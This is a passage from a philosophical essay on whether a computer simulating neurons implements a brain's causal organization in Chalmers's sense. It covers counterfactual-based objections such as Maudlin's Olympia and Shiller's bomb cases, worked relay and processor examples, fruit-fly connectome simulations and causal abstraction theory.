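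The device with the clock and dial does not implement the CSA for our network, because it has no separate parts corresponding to A, B and C. We could define A as on when the dial is at 1 and the clock is at tick 3 or at tick 5 or later, when the dial is at 2 and the clock is at tick 1 or at tick 3 or later, and whenever the dial is at 3. B and C would have similar definitions. But all three would depend on the same clock and dial, so nobody could change A while leaving B and C alone. Chalmers notes that if we allowed components of this kind, any system that implemented an FSA would automatically implement the corresponding CSA, so requiring the system to have parts would add no further constraint.

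He also thinks the CSA handles people who are blind, deaf and completely paralysed, and so might seem to have minds without inputs or outputs. Their neurons still depend on one another in complicated ways, and if one neuron were in a different state, others would still respond differently.

### How strict is the condition on parts?

Chalmers estimates how unlikely a system is to implement a complex CSA by accident. A CSA with 1,000 components and 10 possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and each state has to lead to the right successor out of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy all these constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The same calculation for our network, with eight states and eight possible successors for each, gives one chance in 8⁸, or about 17 million.

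These figures are for a single mapping, but Putnam chose his mapping after seeing what the rock did. If a device has three parts with two states each, there are only 48 ways to match them to the network (six ways to pair the parts with A, B and C, times eight ways to decide which state of each part counts as on). The chance that at least one works is still at most about one in 350,000. But any real piece of matter has far more than two states, and we could group these in an enormous number of ways, which Chalmers's estimate doesn't account for.

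Chalmers himself describes a case in which the freedom matters. A system has three parts, each of which stores a string of symbols. At every step, each part replaces its string with all three old strings joined together, followed by the latest input. Each part then holds a complete record of the system's previous state and the latest input, so we can label its new state with whatever value the CSA's table requires. The parts are in separate regions and the counterfactuals hold, so by Chalmers's definition this system implements the CSA, even though it only copies and joins strings.

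No one could keep such a system running for long, because its strings triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers estimates that a system with enough components for a brain would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He still thinks the definition ought to exclude such systems. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that the states be causally relevant to what the system does, but leaves the details to others. So meeting the definition is good evidence that a real machine's parts interact in the right way, but the definition doesn't fully specify which interactions count.

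Chalmers also worries that the demand for distinct regions excludes too much. With virtual memory, a computer can store a value wherever there is free space and track it with a pointer, so no region belongs permanently to any one component. He could relax the demand, but if he dropped it, the clock and dial would count as an implementation again. He also suggests defining implementation in two stages. The computer implements a more complicated CSA in the ordinary way, with separate regions for its components, and this CSA bears a purely mathematical relation to the one we are interested in.

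The two-stage version would make it easier for a simulated brain to count as an implementation, but it would also weaken the argument that the simulation has the brain's causal topology. Physically, the machine would have the topology of the complicated CSA, with its pointers and memory addresses. To conclude that it also has the brain's topology, we would have to assume that the mathematical relation between the two CSAs preserves causal structure.

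Chalmers accepts that a system can implement several automata at once. An observer can choose which of them to talk about, but the system implements them all regardless. If a powerful computer ran two suitable programs at once, he would expect two minds, so he suggests ascribing mental properties to a system together with a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) rather than to the system alone.

In a published commentary on Chalmers's article, Curtis Brown objected that CSAs are too powerful to be a model of computation in the usual sense. A component's rule can be any function of the entire old state, so a CSA can do in one step a calculation that takes an ordinary computer millions of steps. This may not matter for Chalmers's purpose, since he presents the CSA as a common format into which we can translate Turing machines, cellular automata and programs. But we learn little about how much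 work a system does between one state and the next from knowing that it implements a CSA. In another commentary, Marcin Miłkowski argued that abstract models leave out some of the causal structure of physical computers, and that an account of implementation should describe the mechanism too.

Egan (2012) argues that computational models in cognitive science typically don't satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation, so that notion can't be the foundation he wanted for the field. She also thinks that scientists needn't worry about Putnam's deviant mappings, because an explanation in cognitive science takes account of how a creature uses a computation. This may be right about psychology, but it doesn't help us decide whether a simulated brain has the same causal topology as a real one, because the simulation's builder copies the parts and their interactions, whatever the brain uses them for.

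### Machinery that never moves

Chalmers avoids the conclusion that rocks have minds by placing conditions on what a system would do in states it never enters. But it is strange to think that a person's present experience could depend on this. Suppose our relay network has settled into (1,0,1), and someone cuts the wire from B to C. B is off, so the wire was carrying no signal, and C stays on because A is on. The network behaves exactly as it would have without the cut. Yet it no longer implements the CSA, because two rows of the table have changed: (0,1,0) would now lead to (0,0,0), and (0,1,1) would lead to (1,0,0). If the network were a brain, would cutting the wire have changed its experience?

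Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), turned this worry into an argument against computational theories of consciousness. He imagined a computer made of water troughs, each of which is either full or empty and serves as a square on a Turing machine's tape. *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post that recaps the argument, describes the normal version of this machine as jumping back and forth along the troughs, filling some and draining others according to its program. Suppose one particular run is meant to give the machine a toothache. Maudlin imagined recording exactly what the machine does on that run, then rearranging the troughs so that a new machine, which he called Olympia, could do the same filling and draining while moving along them in a fixed order.

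Olympia alone is little better than a recording, because it would follow the same routine even if the troughs had started out differently. Maudlin therefore attaches spare copies of the original machine, one of which would take over if any trough differed from its recorded state. With these copies, the device would respond correctly to every input, so it implements the original program. On the recorded run, every trough is as expected and the copies never move.

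Now suppose the copies rust and seize up. The counterfactuals are no longer true, so the device no longer implements the program, but nothing happens differently on this run. The rust removes the toothache if consciousness depends on running the program, but makes no difference if consciousness depends only on what physically happens during the run. In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Gray Hardcastle summarises Maudlin as thinking that the computationalist has three commitments that can't all be true, one of which is that consciousness requires a nontrivial computation. The others, in outline, are that running the right program is enough for consciousness, and that two systems with the same physical activity have the same experiences.

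Chalmers acknowledges the problem in a footnote to his paper about the rock. He describes it much as the cut-wire example does, admits that such counterfactuals are part of what he means by computational organization, and says that Maudlin's argument needs a thorough separate treatment. He could avoid the problem by giving up the idea that the same activity guarantees the same experience. But that idea is attractive, and his own fading argument was meant to make us suspicious of experiences that disappear without affecting anything the subject says or does.

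*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) objects that Maudlin's machine, Olympia, fails a test for real computation, which is that the input has to be an active cause of what the machine does. This seems fair, since Olympia follows a fixed routine whatever is in its troughs. But the objection doesn't help with the cut wire. In the settled network, A and C actively keep each other on before and after the cut, which removes only a connection that was not in use.

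Hardcastle replies that Maudlin has misunderstood the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and a computation. An algorithm covers every input the machine might receive, while a computation happens on a particular occasion. If experience depends on the computation, a computationalist could agree with Maudlin that machinery for handling inputs that don't occur on that occasion is irrelevant.

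Colin Klein's 2008 reply develops a similar idea in terms of dispositions. On his view, whether a system is computing depends on how its active parts are disposed to behave because of their intrinsic properties. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without the extra structure it would need for others. Cutting the wire stops the network from running through its whole table, but A and C still have the same dispositions to keep each other on, so their present activity is the same computation as before.

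The difficulty for a view like this is to say how much of the table a system can lose. Putnam's rock would still fail, since it doesn't reliably go through even one sequence. But suppose there are three separate music boxes, and each reliably plays back the history of one unit from the run that starts at (1,0,0). The first goes on, off, on, on; the second off, on, off, off; and the third off, on, on, on. If one run is enough, we need another reason to say that the boxes don't implement that run of the network. The obvious reason is that none of them affects the others.

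### The bomb that never explodes

Derek Shiller has recently raised a similar problem that does not need a contrived machine. His paper, "Bomb Threats for Functionalists", is forthcoming in *Erkenntnis* according to PhilPeople, and a blogger discusses it in *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*. In his example, an ordinary person stands next to a bomb so sensitive that it has a high chance of going off in any given millisecond. An explosion would vaporise the person's whole brain, but by luck the bomb never goes off.

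Surely the person is conscious the whole time. But while the bomb is there, a neuron that is about to fire is much more likely to be vaporized than to affect its neighbours. Brain states no longer lead reliably to their usual successors, so the person seems to have lost the functional organization on which their experience is supposed to depend.

Chalmers's definition leaves room for a reply at exactly this point. When he says that a system in state X must go to Y however it came to be in X, he adds that we might want to rule out extraordinary environmental circumstances, or might not. Shiller's examples show that it is hard to say which circumstances to rule out. The blogger goes through his objections to several proposals:

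- We could ignore all outside forces, but brains need some of them, such as pressure, in order to work.
- We could ignore only abnormal forces. What is normal may depend on how other people live or how our ancestors evolved, and it would be odd if those things determined whether an exact duplicate of someone was conscious.
- We could ignore destructive forces. But the threat need not be destructive. It could come from a device that is very likely to stimulate the person's visual cortex magnetically and happens not to.
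- We could hold fixed the forces that actually act on the brain. Some systems, however, work only because the forces on them vary, and this proposal would count them as unconscious even if they were otherwise organized like us.
- We could say that the brain keeps its dispositions and the bomb would merely stop them from showing. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether something has removed a disposition or only masked it.

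The blogger is more hopeful about the last proposal and suggests counting only dispositions that depend on the inside of the system. Shiller adapts the case to this proposal too, by making the bombs tiny and placing them at the victim's synapses. The blogger still thinks the victim is probably conscious, but trusts the intuition less. We have no experience of such extreme threats inside a brain, whereas we know from driving, sport and combat that people remain conscious when something outside them could easily have gone wrong.

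One reader commented under the post that the problem may come from looking at milliseconds. Over a short enough interval, even this bomb is unlikely to explode, and the brain tends to behave normally when it doesn't. This might work for a description of the brain in continuous time, but it helps Chalmers less because a CSA moves in discrete steps. If a step lasts a millisecond or more, then whatever state the brain is in, the bomb will most likely have vaporised it by the next step.

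Koons and Pruss use a related case against the view that mental states require counterfactuals about inputs and outputs. They adapt it from Harry Frankfurt, who used it to argue that free will does not require the ability to do otherwise. A manipulator has a script for someone's mental life and would intervene in the person's brain if they began to depart from it. The person happens to follow the script unaided, so the manipulator never intervenes. Because of the manipulator, it is no longer true that the person would have reacted differently to a different input, but it is hard to believe that someone who never intervened has deprived the person of a mind.

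These cases count against the claim that experience depends on causal topology as Chalmers defines it, because they seem to change the topology without changing the experience. The blogger concludes that they are evidence against computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if and only if it implements the right kind of program, since whether something implements a program depends on how it would respond to inputs it never gets. The cases don't show that a computer lacks a brain's causal topology, because a normal computer has no bomb beside it and no rusted parts, and so may satisfy all the counterfactuals that Chalmers's definition requires.

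The blogger instead explains consciousness by what actually causes what. Shiller thinks that functionalists need unused dispositions to keep their view from becoming absurd, and he cites Chalmers's paper about the rock. The blogger replies that a wall and a laptop running Microsoft Word differ greatly in what goes on inside them, regardless of what they would have done in other circumstances. On this view, the bomb and the manipulator don't affect consciousness because they never act, and neither does cutting an unused wire. The three music boxes still don't count, because no box affects another.

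However, a theory based on actual causes may not be able to ignore counterfactuals entirely. When our network has settled into (1,0,1), C keeps B off, which is one of the five dependencies, but no unit changes state. To say that C is doing anything to B, we have to say that B would turn on if C were off. Brains rely on inhibition as well as excitation, so the theory would need to keep some counterfactuals of this kind while ignoring others, such as what C would do if A were off and B were on. If such a theory were correct, knowing how a simulation would respond to every possible change would not be enough to tell us whether it shares what matters in a brain. We would also have to find out what the hardware actually does as it computes each neuron's next state.

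## What happens inside a clocked computer that simulates neurons?

A computer that simulates neurons repeats a few simple physical operations billions of times a second. In a basic design, five kinds of component do nearly all the work:

- Memory is a large array of storage cells in groups called words. Each word holds one number as a pattern of charges or voltages, and has an address that distinguishes it from the others.
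- Registers are a small set of storage places inside the processor. The processor can calculate only with numbers that are in registers, so it first has to copy them from memory.
- The arithmetic unit is a network of transistors connected to the registers. When the voltages for two numbers reach its input wires, the voltages for their sum, or for the result of some other simple operation, appear on its output wires.
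- The program counter is a register that holds the address of the next instruction. Instructions are numbers too, and sit in memory along with the data.
- The clock is a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. When it rises, registers can take in whatever is on their input wires, and they then hold it until a later tick.

The clock is necessary because signals take time to pass through transistors, and some routes are slower than others. Without it, registers would often store the results of unfinished calculations.

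The processor fetches each instruction before carrying it out. The voltages in the program counter select a word of memory, and the contents of that word travel to the processor, where they switch some connections on and others off. For example, a "load" instruction connects a memory word to a register, and an "and" instruction connects two registers to the arithmetic unit. The program counter then moves on to the next instruction, unless the current one is a jump, which puts a different address in the counter.

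### One update step

Consider again the three-unit network in which A′ = C, B′ = A and not C, and C′ = A or B. A program could keep the current values of A, B and C in words 100, 101 and 102, and collect their next values in words 200, 201 and 202. If the network is in state (1,0,0), one update step goes as follows, where R1 and R2 are two registers:

| | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load C (word 102) into R1 | R1 = 0 |
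| 2 | Store R1 in word 200 | next A = 0 |
| 3 | Load A (word 100) into R1 | R1 = 1 |
| 4 | Load C (word 102) into R2 | R2 = 0 |
| 5 | Invert R2 | R2 = 1 |
| 6 | Put "R1 and R2" in R1 | R1 = 1 |
| 7 | Store R1 in word 201 | next B = 1 |
| 8 | Load A (word 100) into R1 | R1 = 1 |
| 9 | Load B (word 101) into R2 | R2 = 0 |
| 10 | Put "R1 or R2" in R1 | R1 = 1 |
| 11 | Store R1 in word 202 | next C = 1 |
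| 12–17 | Copy words 200, 201 and 202 to words 100, 101 and 102, one at a time, through R1 | current state = (0,1,1) |
| 18 | Jump back to instruction 1 | the next update step begins |

If the machine completes one instruction per clock cycle, the update step takes 18 cycles. Real processors are less regular, because they overlap many instructions but may wait hundreds of cycles for a word from main memory.

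A program can simulate thousands of neurons with one set of instructions. It keeps the address of the current neuron's values in a register and runs the instructions on whatever is stored there. It then increases the address to get to the next neuron and jumps back to the first instruction, repeating this until it has processed every neuron.

### Why the program needs a second copy

The program collects the next values in separate words so that it calculates every unit's new value from the old ones. Suppose it instead overwrote each unit's value as soon as it had calculated the new one, in the order A, B, C. Starting from (1,0,0), A becomes 0 because C is 0. B should come on because A was on, but A's word already holds 0, so B stays off. C stays off too, since the words for A and B both hold 0. The result is (0,0,0), which the network would never leave, instead of (0,1,1).

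Changing the update order doesn't solve the problem. Updating B first, then A, then C gives the right result from (1,0,0), but from (0,0,1), which should lead to (1,0,0), it gives (1,0,1). All six orders give the wrong result from (0,0,1), because A's next value depends on the old C and C's next value depends on the old A. Whichever of the two the program updates first, it overwrites a value it needs to update the other. The program therefore has to store the old values until it no longer needs them.

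At the end of the step, the computer copies the new values into words 100, 101 and 102 one at a time, so on the way from (1,0,0) to (0,1,1) the words briefly hold (0,0,0) and then (0,1,0). If we read them at every clock cycle, they would seem to break the network's rules, since (0,0,0) should lead only to itself. They follow the rules only if we read them at the ends of update steps.

### A simulated fly

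In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated most of the nervous system of an adult fruit fly. They started from a connectome, a map of neurons and synapses that other researchers had made from electron-microscope images of one female. Their network has 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connections, made up of 35.7 million synapses. They ran it in a program called Brian 2 with an update step of 0.1 milliseconds. Each run used only two processor cores and 12 GiB of memory.

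Each simulated neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. The two main numbers that the program stores for it are a membrane voltage, *v*, and an input, *g*, that fades with time. *v*₀ is the voltage at rest. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which runs a similar model on chips designed to resemble networks of neurons, gives these equations:

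```
dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / 20 ms
dg/dt = −g / 5 ms
```

In the first equation, the voltage moves towards its resting value plus the input, and in the second, the input decays. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) lists the other constants. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts. If the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches other neurons after 1.8 milliseconds. For every synapse in a connection, it raises *g* in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts if the connection is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the connection is inhibitory.

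In each update step, the program moves *v* about 0.5 percent of the way towards *v*₀ + *g* and reduces *g* by about 2 percent. If a spike arrives at a resting neuron through 100 excitatory synapses, *g* jumps to 27.5 millivolts, and in the next step the voltage rises by about 0.14 millivolts. That spike alone won't make the neuron fire. According to Minnick and colleagues, it would have to arrive through roughly 160 synapses.

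The 1.8-millisecond delay lasts 18 update steps, so no neuron's next voltage depends on what another neuron is doing in the same step. The program can therefore overwrite the voltages without keeping a second copy, as long as it records the spikes still in transit. Any CSA for the simulation must include this record in its state, because what the network does next depends on those spikes as well as on the present voltages.

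A 3 GHz processor goes through 300,000 clock cycles in 0.1 milliseconds, which is fewer than two for each of the fly's neurons. Updating a neuron takes several instructions, so a single core that updated the neurons one at a time would run slower than the living fly. This doesn't affect the result, because each step advances simulated time by 0.1 milliseconds however long the machine takes to compute it. A far more detailed simulation, of a mouse's whole cortex, ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who co-led the project, told GeekWire that the machine needed up to 32 seconds for each simulated second.

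Minnick and colleagues also connected their network to a simulated fly body and let it walk through nine arenas that contained 32 sources of odour behind walls. Smells and approaching objects determined how often the network's sensory neurons fired, and the activity of its leg motor neurons drove the body's steps. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the sources on average. When they shuffled the connections between neurons, while preserving each neuron's number of connections and whether it excited or inhibited others, the fly reached only 18 percent.

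Inside the computer, the shuffle changed only the list of which neurons receive each neuron's spikes. The result shows that this list affects what the machine does and is not just a label that helps the researchers read the output. It doesn't show that the simulated neurons affect one another the way real ones do, because a processor has to look up every entry in the list.

### Sharing the work among many processors

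A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units, and large groups of them can carry out the same instruction on different data at once. This suits a simulation in which every neuron follows the same equations. Asis moved a 139,248-neuron model of a fly's brain onto a graphics processor, again with an update step of 0.1 milliseconds. The move changed how the program arranged data in memory and grouped its calculations, but not the equations.

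When several processors update the same value at once, one update can overwrite another. Suppose two spikes reach a neuron in the same step, each should add 3 to its input, and separate processors handle them. If both processors load the old input, 0, before either stores a result, both will store 3, and the input will end up as 3 instead of 6. Programmers call this a race condition. One remedy is to make each processor wait while another is using the value, but with billions of neurons, the waiting slows the simulation considerably.

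Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, avoid the problem by assigning each memory location to a single thread, a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on 18,432 linked computers with 11.2 million cores in total. They divided the neurons among the computers, then among each computer's threads. Every thread goes through the list of spikes that have arrived, but acts only on the synapses that lead to its own neurons. No two threads write to the same location at once, so no updates are lost.

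Spikes sent to a neuron on another computer travel as messages over a network. The delays in this model range from 1 to 354 update steps, with an average of about 76, so most messages are not urgent. The program sends the urgent ones first, then uses spare time to send others early. A message may arrive well before the step when it should take effect, and the receiving computer holds it until then. The timing of events in the hardware can therefore differ a good deal from their timing in the simulated brain without changing the result.

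CerebroSim can also save memory by not storing a list of synapses. Its connections are random, within limits that Feng and colleagues derived from brain scans, so they are not the wiring of any actual person. When a neuron fires, the program can regenerate the same connections every time by feeding a fixed starting number into a random-number generator, so these synapses are not stored anywhere in the machine between spikes.

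The machine can still have the model's causal topology, because Chalmers's definition doesn't require a place for each synapse. If a connection never changes, it belongs to the rule for updating the neurons and not to the list of states, so the machine only has to apply the rule reliably. If the synapses changed through learning, their strengths would be part of the state, and the machine would have to store them.

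### Testing the machine by intervention

To decide whether a computer that runs the three-unit program implements the network's CSA under Chalmers's definition, we first have to divide the machine into parts that match the units. The natural choice is word 100 for A, word 101 for B and word 102 for C. A word counts as on if it holds 1 and off if it holds 0. We read the words only at the end of an update step, when the program counter is about to select instruction 1 again.

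On this mapping, the machine passes. If the three words are set to any of the eight states and the program runs for 18 clock cycles, the words will then hold the successor given in the network's table. The earlier contents of the registers and words 200 to 202 make no difference, because the program overwrites them before using them. The current values of A, B and C are therefore the only variables that affect the next state.

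We can also test one dependency at a time. Suppose the relay network is in (1,0,0) and someone switches relay A off. The state becomes (0,0,0) and remains so after the next update. Otherwise the next state would have been (0,1,1), so B and C both depend on A. The corresponding intervention in the computer is to write 0 into word 100 between update steps. Eighteen cycles later the three words hold (0,0,0), matching the relays. Similar tests reveal the other dependencies and none that the relays lack. For instance, changing B's word never affects the next value of A.

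The machine therefore succeeds where Putnam's rock and the device with a clock and a dial failed. It will go from (1,1,0) to (0,1,1) whenever someone sets it to (1,1,0), and anyone can rewrite one memory word without changing the others.

Any physical network needs some allowance for the time between settled states. A relay takes time to switch, and while it does, its contact is neither open nor closed, so the table is true of the relays only when they have settled. A critic may object that we chose the moments at which the computer matches the table and ignored the other 17 cycles, but the choice is not arbitrary, since the position of the program counter is a physical fact about the machine. Still, much more happens between two settled states in the computer than in the relays.

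The results also depend on the program staying in memory and the processor working. If someone erased instruction 10, C would no longer respond to B. Chalmers would treat the processor as part of what maintains the pattern. He calls the homunculus that takes over every neuron's job "a kind of causal facilitator", which ensures that the states bear the right relations to one another. One could say something similar about a brain's blood supply, without which no neuron would affect any other. The comparison is imperfect because the processor carries every signal in the simulation, while blood doesn't carry the signal from one neuron to the next.

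Nobody could test every state of the simulated fly, but Minnick and colleagues did many single interventions on it. In one, they stimulated visual neurons that respond to approaching objects. This made the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, fire 44.7 times a second. When they shuffled the connections, it didn't fire at all. These visual neurons also drive the giant fibre in living flies.

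In another test, stimulating the giant fibre should have activated the motor neuron for the jump, but it had no effect. In the animal, an electrical junction joins the two cells, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a strong enough connection by hand, the motor neuron responded.

This failure came from the model, which differed from the fly. The computer did what the model specified. In a successful simulation of a brain, the machine implements the model's CSA, and that CSA describes the brain. The three-unit program easily meets both conditions because we know everything about its target. For real brains, whether the second condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much detail the model includes.

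### When a coarse causal model is true of a finer one

A model with three units leaves out nearly everything that happens in the computer. Researchers who study causal abstraction have worked out when such a model is still true of a more detailed system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply this work to implementation and present it as a more precise version of what Chalmers sought.

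They start with a causal model, which consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that fixes its value from the values of certain others. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a constant, then run the model to see which other variables change. Their definitions assume that no variable can influence itself through a loop, but A and C influence each other. We can remove this loop by treating A at one step and A at the next as two variables, so that influence runs only forwards in time.

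The computer then has a fine causal model, *L*, and the network a coarse one, *H*. Even if we leave out the stored instructions, *L* needs nine variables for every clock cycle, namely the six data words, the two registers and the program counter. That makes 162 variables per update step, compared with three in *H*. To relate the two models we need a map *τ*, which translates values in *L* into values in *H*, and a map *ω*, which translates interventions in the same way. The coarse model is true of the fine one if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

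```
τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)
```

Intervening on the computer and then translating the result must give the same network state as translating the intervention and then applying it to the network. For example, suppose the state is (1,0,0), and let *i* be the intervention of writing 0 into word 100. Running the computer then leaves 0 in all three words, which *τ* translates as (0,0,0). The translated intervention, *ω*(*i*), sets A to 0, and running the network from there also gives (0,0,0). The results also match for any combination of changes to A, B and C at the ends of any steps, because the program calculates the correct next state from every state.

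We can check this kind of claim for a computer from its design. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes the same point about artificial neural networks, where the fine model is known perfectly, whereas in the natural sciences it is usually only an approximation. If the agreement is inexact, for instance because the program rounds its numbers, researchers can measure the gap. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives such a measure from the requirement that the two routes agree.

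By itself, the requirement is too weak. Geiger and colleagues show that any one-to-one recoding of a system's states counts as a correct description, as long as we also redefine what it means to intervene on one variable. They therefore describe a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable has its own group of fine variables and no two groups overlap. Some fine variables may belong to no group. In their example, a small neural network implements a logic circuit. One part of the circuit, which tests whether two inputs match, corresponds to a pair of units in the network, while four other units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

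Our mapping meets this stricter standard. Word 100 belongs only to A, word 101 only to B and word 102 only to C, each taken at the end of an update step. The registers, the program counter and everything that happens mid-step belong to no group. The device with the clock and dial fails because A, B and C would all have to share the same two parts. Constructive abstraction supports Chalmers's condition that a CSA's components need separate physical counterparts, and a conventional computer meets that condition by using a separate memory address for each component.

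This is a strong case that the machine implements the network's CSA, but not everyone thinks implementation is enough. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish three relations between a machine and what it simulates. In external simulation, an observer merely interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's. Implementation means roughly what it does for Chalmers. Intrinsic realization also requires the mapped states to be the machine's own, meaning that they mark real differences in how it behaves, whatever labels an observer uses. The intervention tests indicate that the three-unit program is an implementation and not merely an external simulation, but they don't establish whether it is also an intrinsic realization.

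*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) points out that a coarse model can be a correct abstraction of a system for one question but not for another. The three-unit model is true of the machine only in this limited sense. It correctly predicts the effects of any change to A, B or C between update steps, but not the effects of changing R1 in the middle of a step, because R1 holds values for all three units in turn and corresponds to none of them.

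## Does passing every interaction through a shared processor change the causal pattern?

When relay A in the three-unit network switches on, its contact sends current to relay B's coil, and no other unit has to do anything. In the computer, no wire runs from A's word of memory to B's. A's value affects B's only because the program instructs the processor to copy it into register R1, combine it with C's value and store the result. The processor then uses the same register and arithmetic unit to work out C's value. A critic may conclude that the computer has the wrong causal pattern, because the network's three units act on one another, often at the same time, while in the computer a central mechanism acts on three passive stores, one operation at a time.

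This objection is about how the computer's parts interact, not what they are made of. Someone could accept that a brain of silicon chips would be conscious, because each chip would signal directly to its neighbours, and still deny that a single processor could have the same causal topology. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers divides objections to artificial intelligence into external ones, which hold that computers could never behave as people do, and internal ones, which hold that they could behave that way without having minds. The shared-processor objection is internal, but it is compatible with the principle of organizational invariance. Chalmers recognises that the principle alone doesn't show that a computer could be conscious. He must also show that a machine that implements the right computation has the right functional organization, and the objection is to this step.

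### Two graphs of the same machine

Drawn across a single update step, the network's five dependencies look like this:

```
old C ───► new A
old A ───► new B
old C ───┤ new B
old A ───► new C
old B ───► new C
```

A drawing of the computer's hardware looks quite different:

```
                     instructions
                          │
                          ▼
word 100 (A) ◄────► registers and ◄────► word 102 (C)
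                    arithmetic unit
                          ▲
                          │
                          ▼
                     word 101 (B)
```

The three words all have the same connections in the hardware drawing, so we can't tell from it that A affects B but B doesn't affect A. If the drawing showed every causal relation in the machine, the critic would be right.

But the drawing leaves out what the instructions are and when the processor carries them out. R1 is one physical object, but it holds different values at different times, and the program always replaces its contents before starting on the next unit. We can therefore treat R1 after each instruction as a separate variable, just as we treated A at one step and A at the next as two variables. The route from A to B then looks like this, with the numbers of the instructions in brackets:

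```
word 100 ─(3)─► R1 ─(6)─► R1 ─(7)─► word 201 ─(14)─► R1 ─(15)─► word 101
```

If we trace every such route through the 18 instructions, we find exactly five dependencies between the old values and the new ones, the same five as in the network. No route leads from B's old value to A's new one, even though both values pass through R1.

It also matters whether the processor's output depends on what it reads. Imagine that a brain's neurons are scattered across the solar system, and a controller makes each one fire at the right moment by following a recorded script. The firing pattern is the same as before, but no neuron affects any other, because the controller would send the same signals whatever the neurons did. If the controller instead detects what each neuron is doing and uses the brain's own rules to decide which ones to stimulate next, the neurons affect one another again, though indirectly.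 The processor in our computer is like the second controller, since what it writes into B's word depends on what it read from A's.

A defender of the simulation can also argue that the dependencies have separate parts in the program, even though they share the same hardware. In the relay network, each dependency has its own wire, which an engineer can cut without touching the others. The three-unit program has five instructions that load an old value to calculate a new one, one for each dependency. If an engineer replaces instruction 8, which loads A to calculate C, with one that puts 0 in R1, C stops depending on A. The other four dependencies survive, including B's dependence on A.

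Not all larger simulations store a separate record of each connection. The fly simulation uses the same instructions for every neuron, but it stores a list of connections, so a programmer can remove one by editing the list. When CerebroSim regenerates its synapses from a starting number, nothing in memory corresponds to a particular synapse, so a programmer would have to write an exception into the program to cut just one. Its neurons can still depend on one another in the way the model specifies, but their links are less independent than those in a brain, where damage to one synapse can leave the next one intact.

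### Changing A in the middle of a step

The computer responds like the network to changes made between update steps, but changes made during a step can have effects that no change to the network's units could produce.

Suppose the network is in state (1,0,0). Without interference, the next state is (0,1,1). Now suppose an engineer stops the clock after instruction 7, when the program has stored B's next value but hasn't started on C's, and changes word 100 from 1 to 0. B's next value is already 1, because the program calculated it while A was still on. Instruction 8 then loads the altered value of A. Since the current values of A and B are now both 0, C's next value is 0 instead of 1. A's next value is 0 either way, so the step ends in (0,1,0).

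No state of the network leads to (0,1,0), because B can come on only if A was on, and in that case C comes on too. The network can therefore be in a state with B on and C off only if someone puts it there. The simulation follows the rules again from the next step, but it goes through (0,0,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) before settling into (1,0,1), three steps later than it otherwise would have.

The result also depends on the order of the program's calculations. If the program calculated C before B, and the engineer changed A in between, the step would end in (0,0,1). When the program runs normally, the order makes no difference. The network has no corresponding order because its three units update at once.

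The critic can fairly say that the computer has causal structure that the network lacks, but that doesn't mean the network's structure is missing from the computer. Suppose the relays are in (1,0,0), and an engineer leaves A alone but disconnects the wire from A to C for a single update. B still receives A's signal and comes on. C receives no signal from A or B, so it stays off, and the relays end up in (0,1,0). Changing A's word halfway through a step therefore has the same effect as interrupting one of A's two connections in the relay network. A neuron's axon can branch in the same way, and damage to one branch could block the signal to one target but not another.

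A fault in R1 is harder to match. If the register sticks at 1, all three units come on together, and no state of the network leads to (1,1,1) either. If it sticks at 0, they all go off. A failure of the relays' power supply would also turn everything off, but unlike R1, the supply doesn't carry signals between units. Connections that are independent in the network can therefore fail together in the computer. An engineer would need to know this to predict the effects of hardware faults, but not to predict the effect of switching A off between update steps.

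Fekete and Edelman raise a more general version of this problem in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012), where they analyse a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons. They point out that people who believe in machine consciousness attribute a machine's mental life entirely to its formal organization, not its material. But matter is organized at many levels in time and space, so anyone who holds this view needs a principled reason for choosing the relevant levels, and the formal structure also has to fit the physical system well.

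In our computer, the program counter's position gives us a physical way to identify the moments when the words follow the network's table. But this doesn't explain why a mind should depend on what is true at those moments rather than on what happens from one clock cycle to the next.

Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine behaviour, which rules out coarser levels but leaves more than one candidate. Clock cycles determine what the computer does at least as fully as update steps, and molecules determine what a brain does at least as fully as neurons. Chalmers could say that he doesn't need to choose, because a system has a mind if it has the right organization at any one level. Fekete and Edelman's demand is a problem for him only if a system has a single privileged level, which would need its own argument.

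### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

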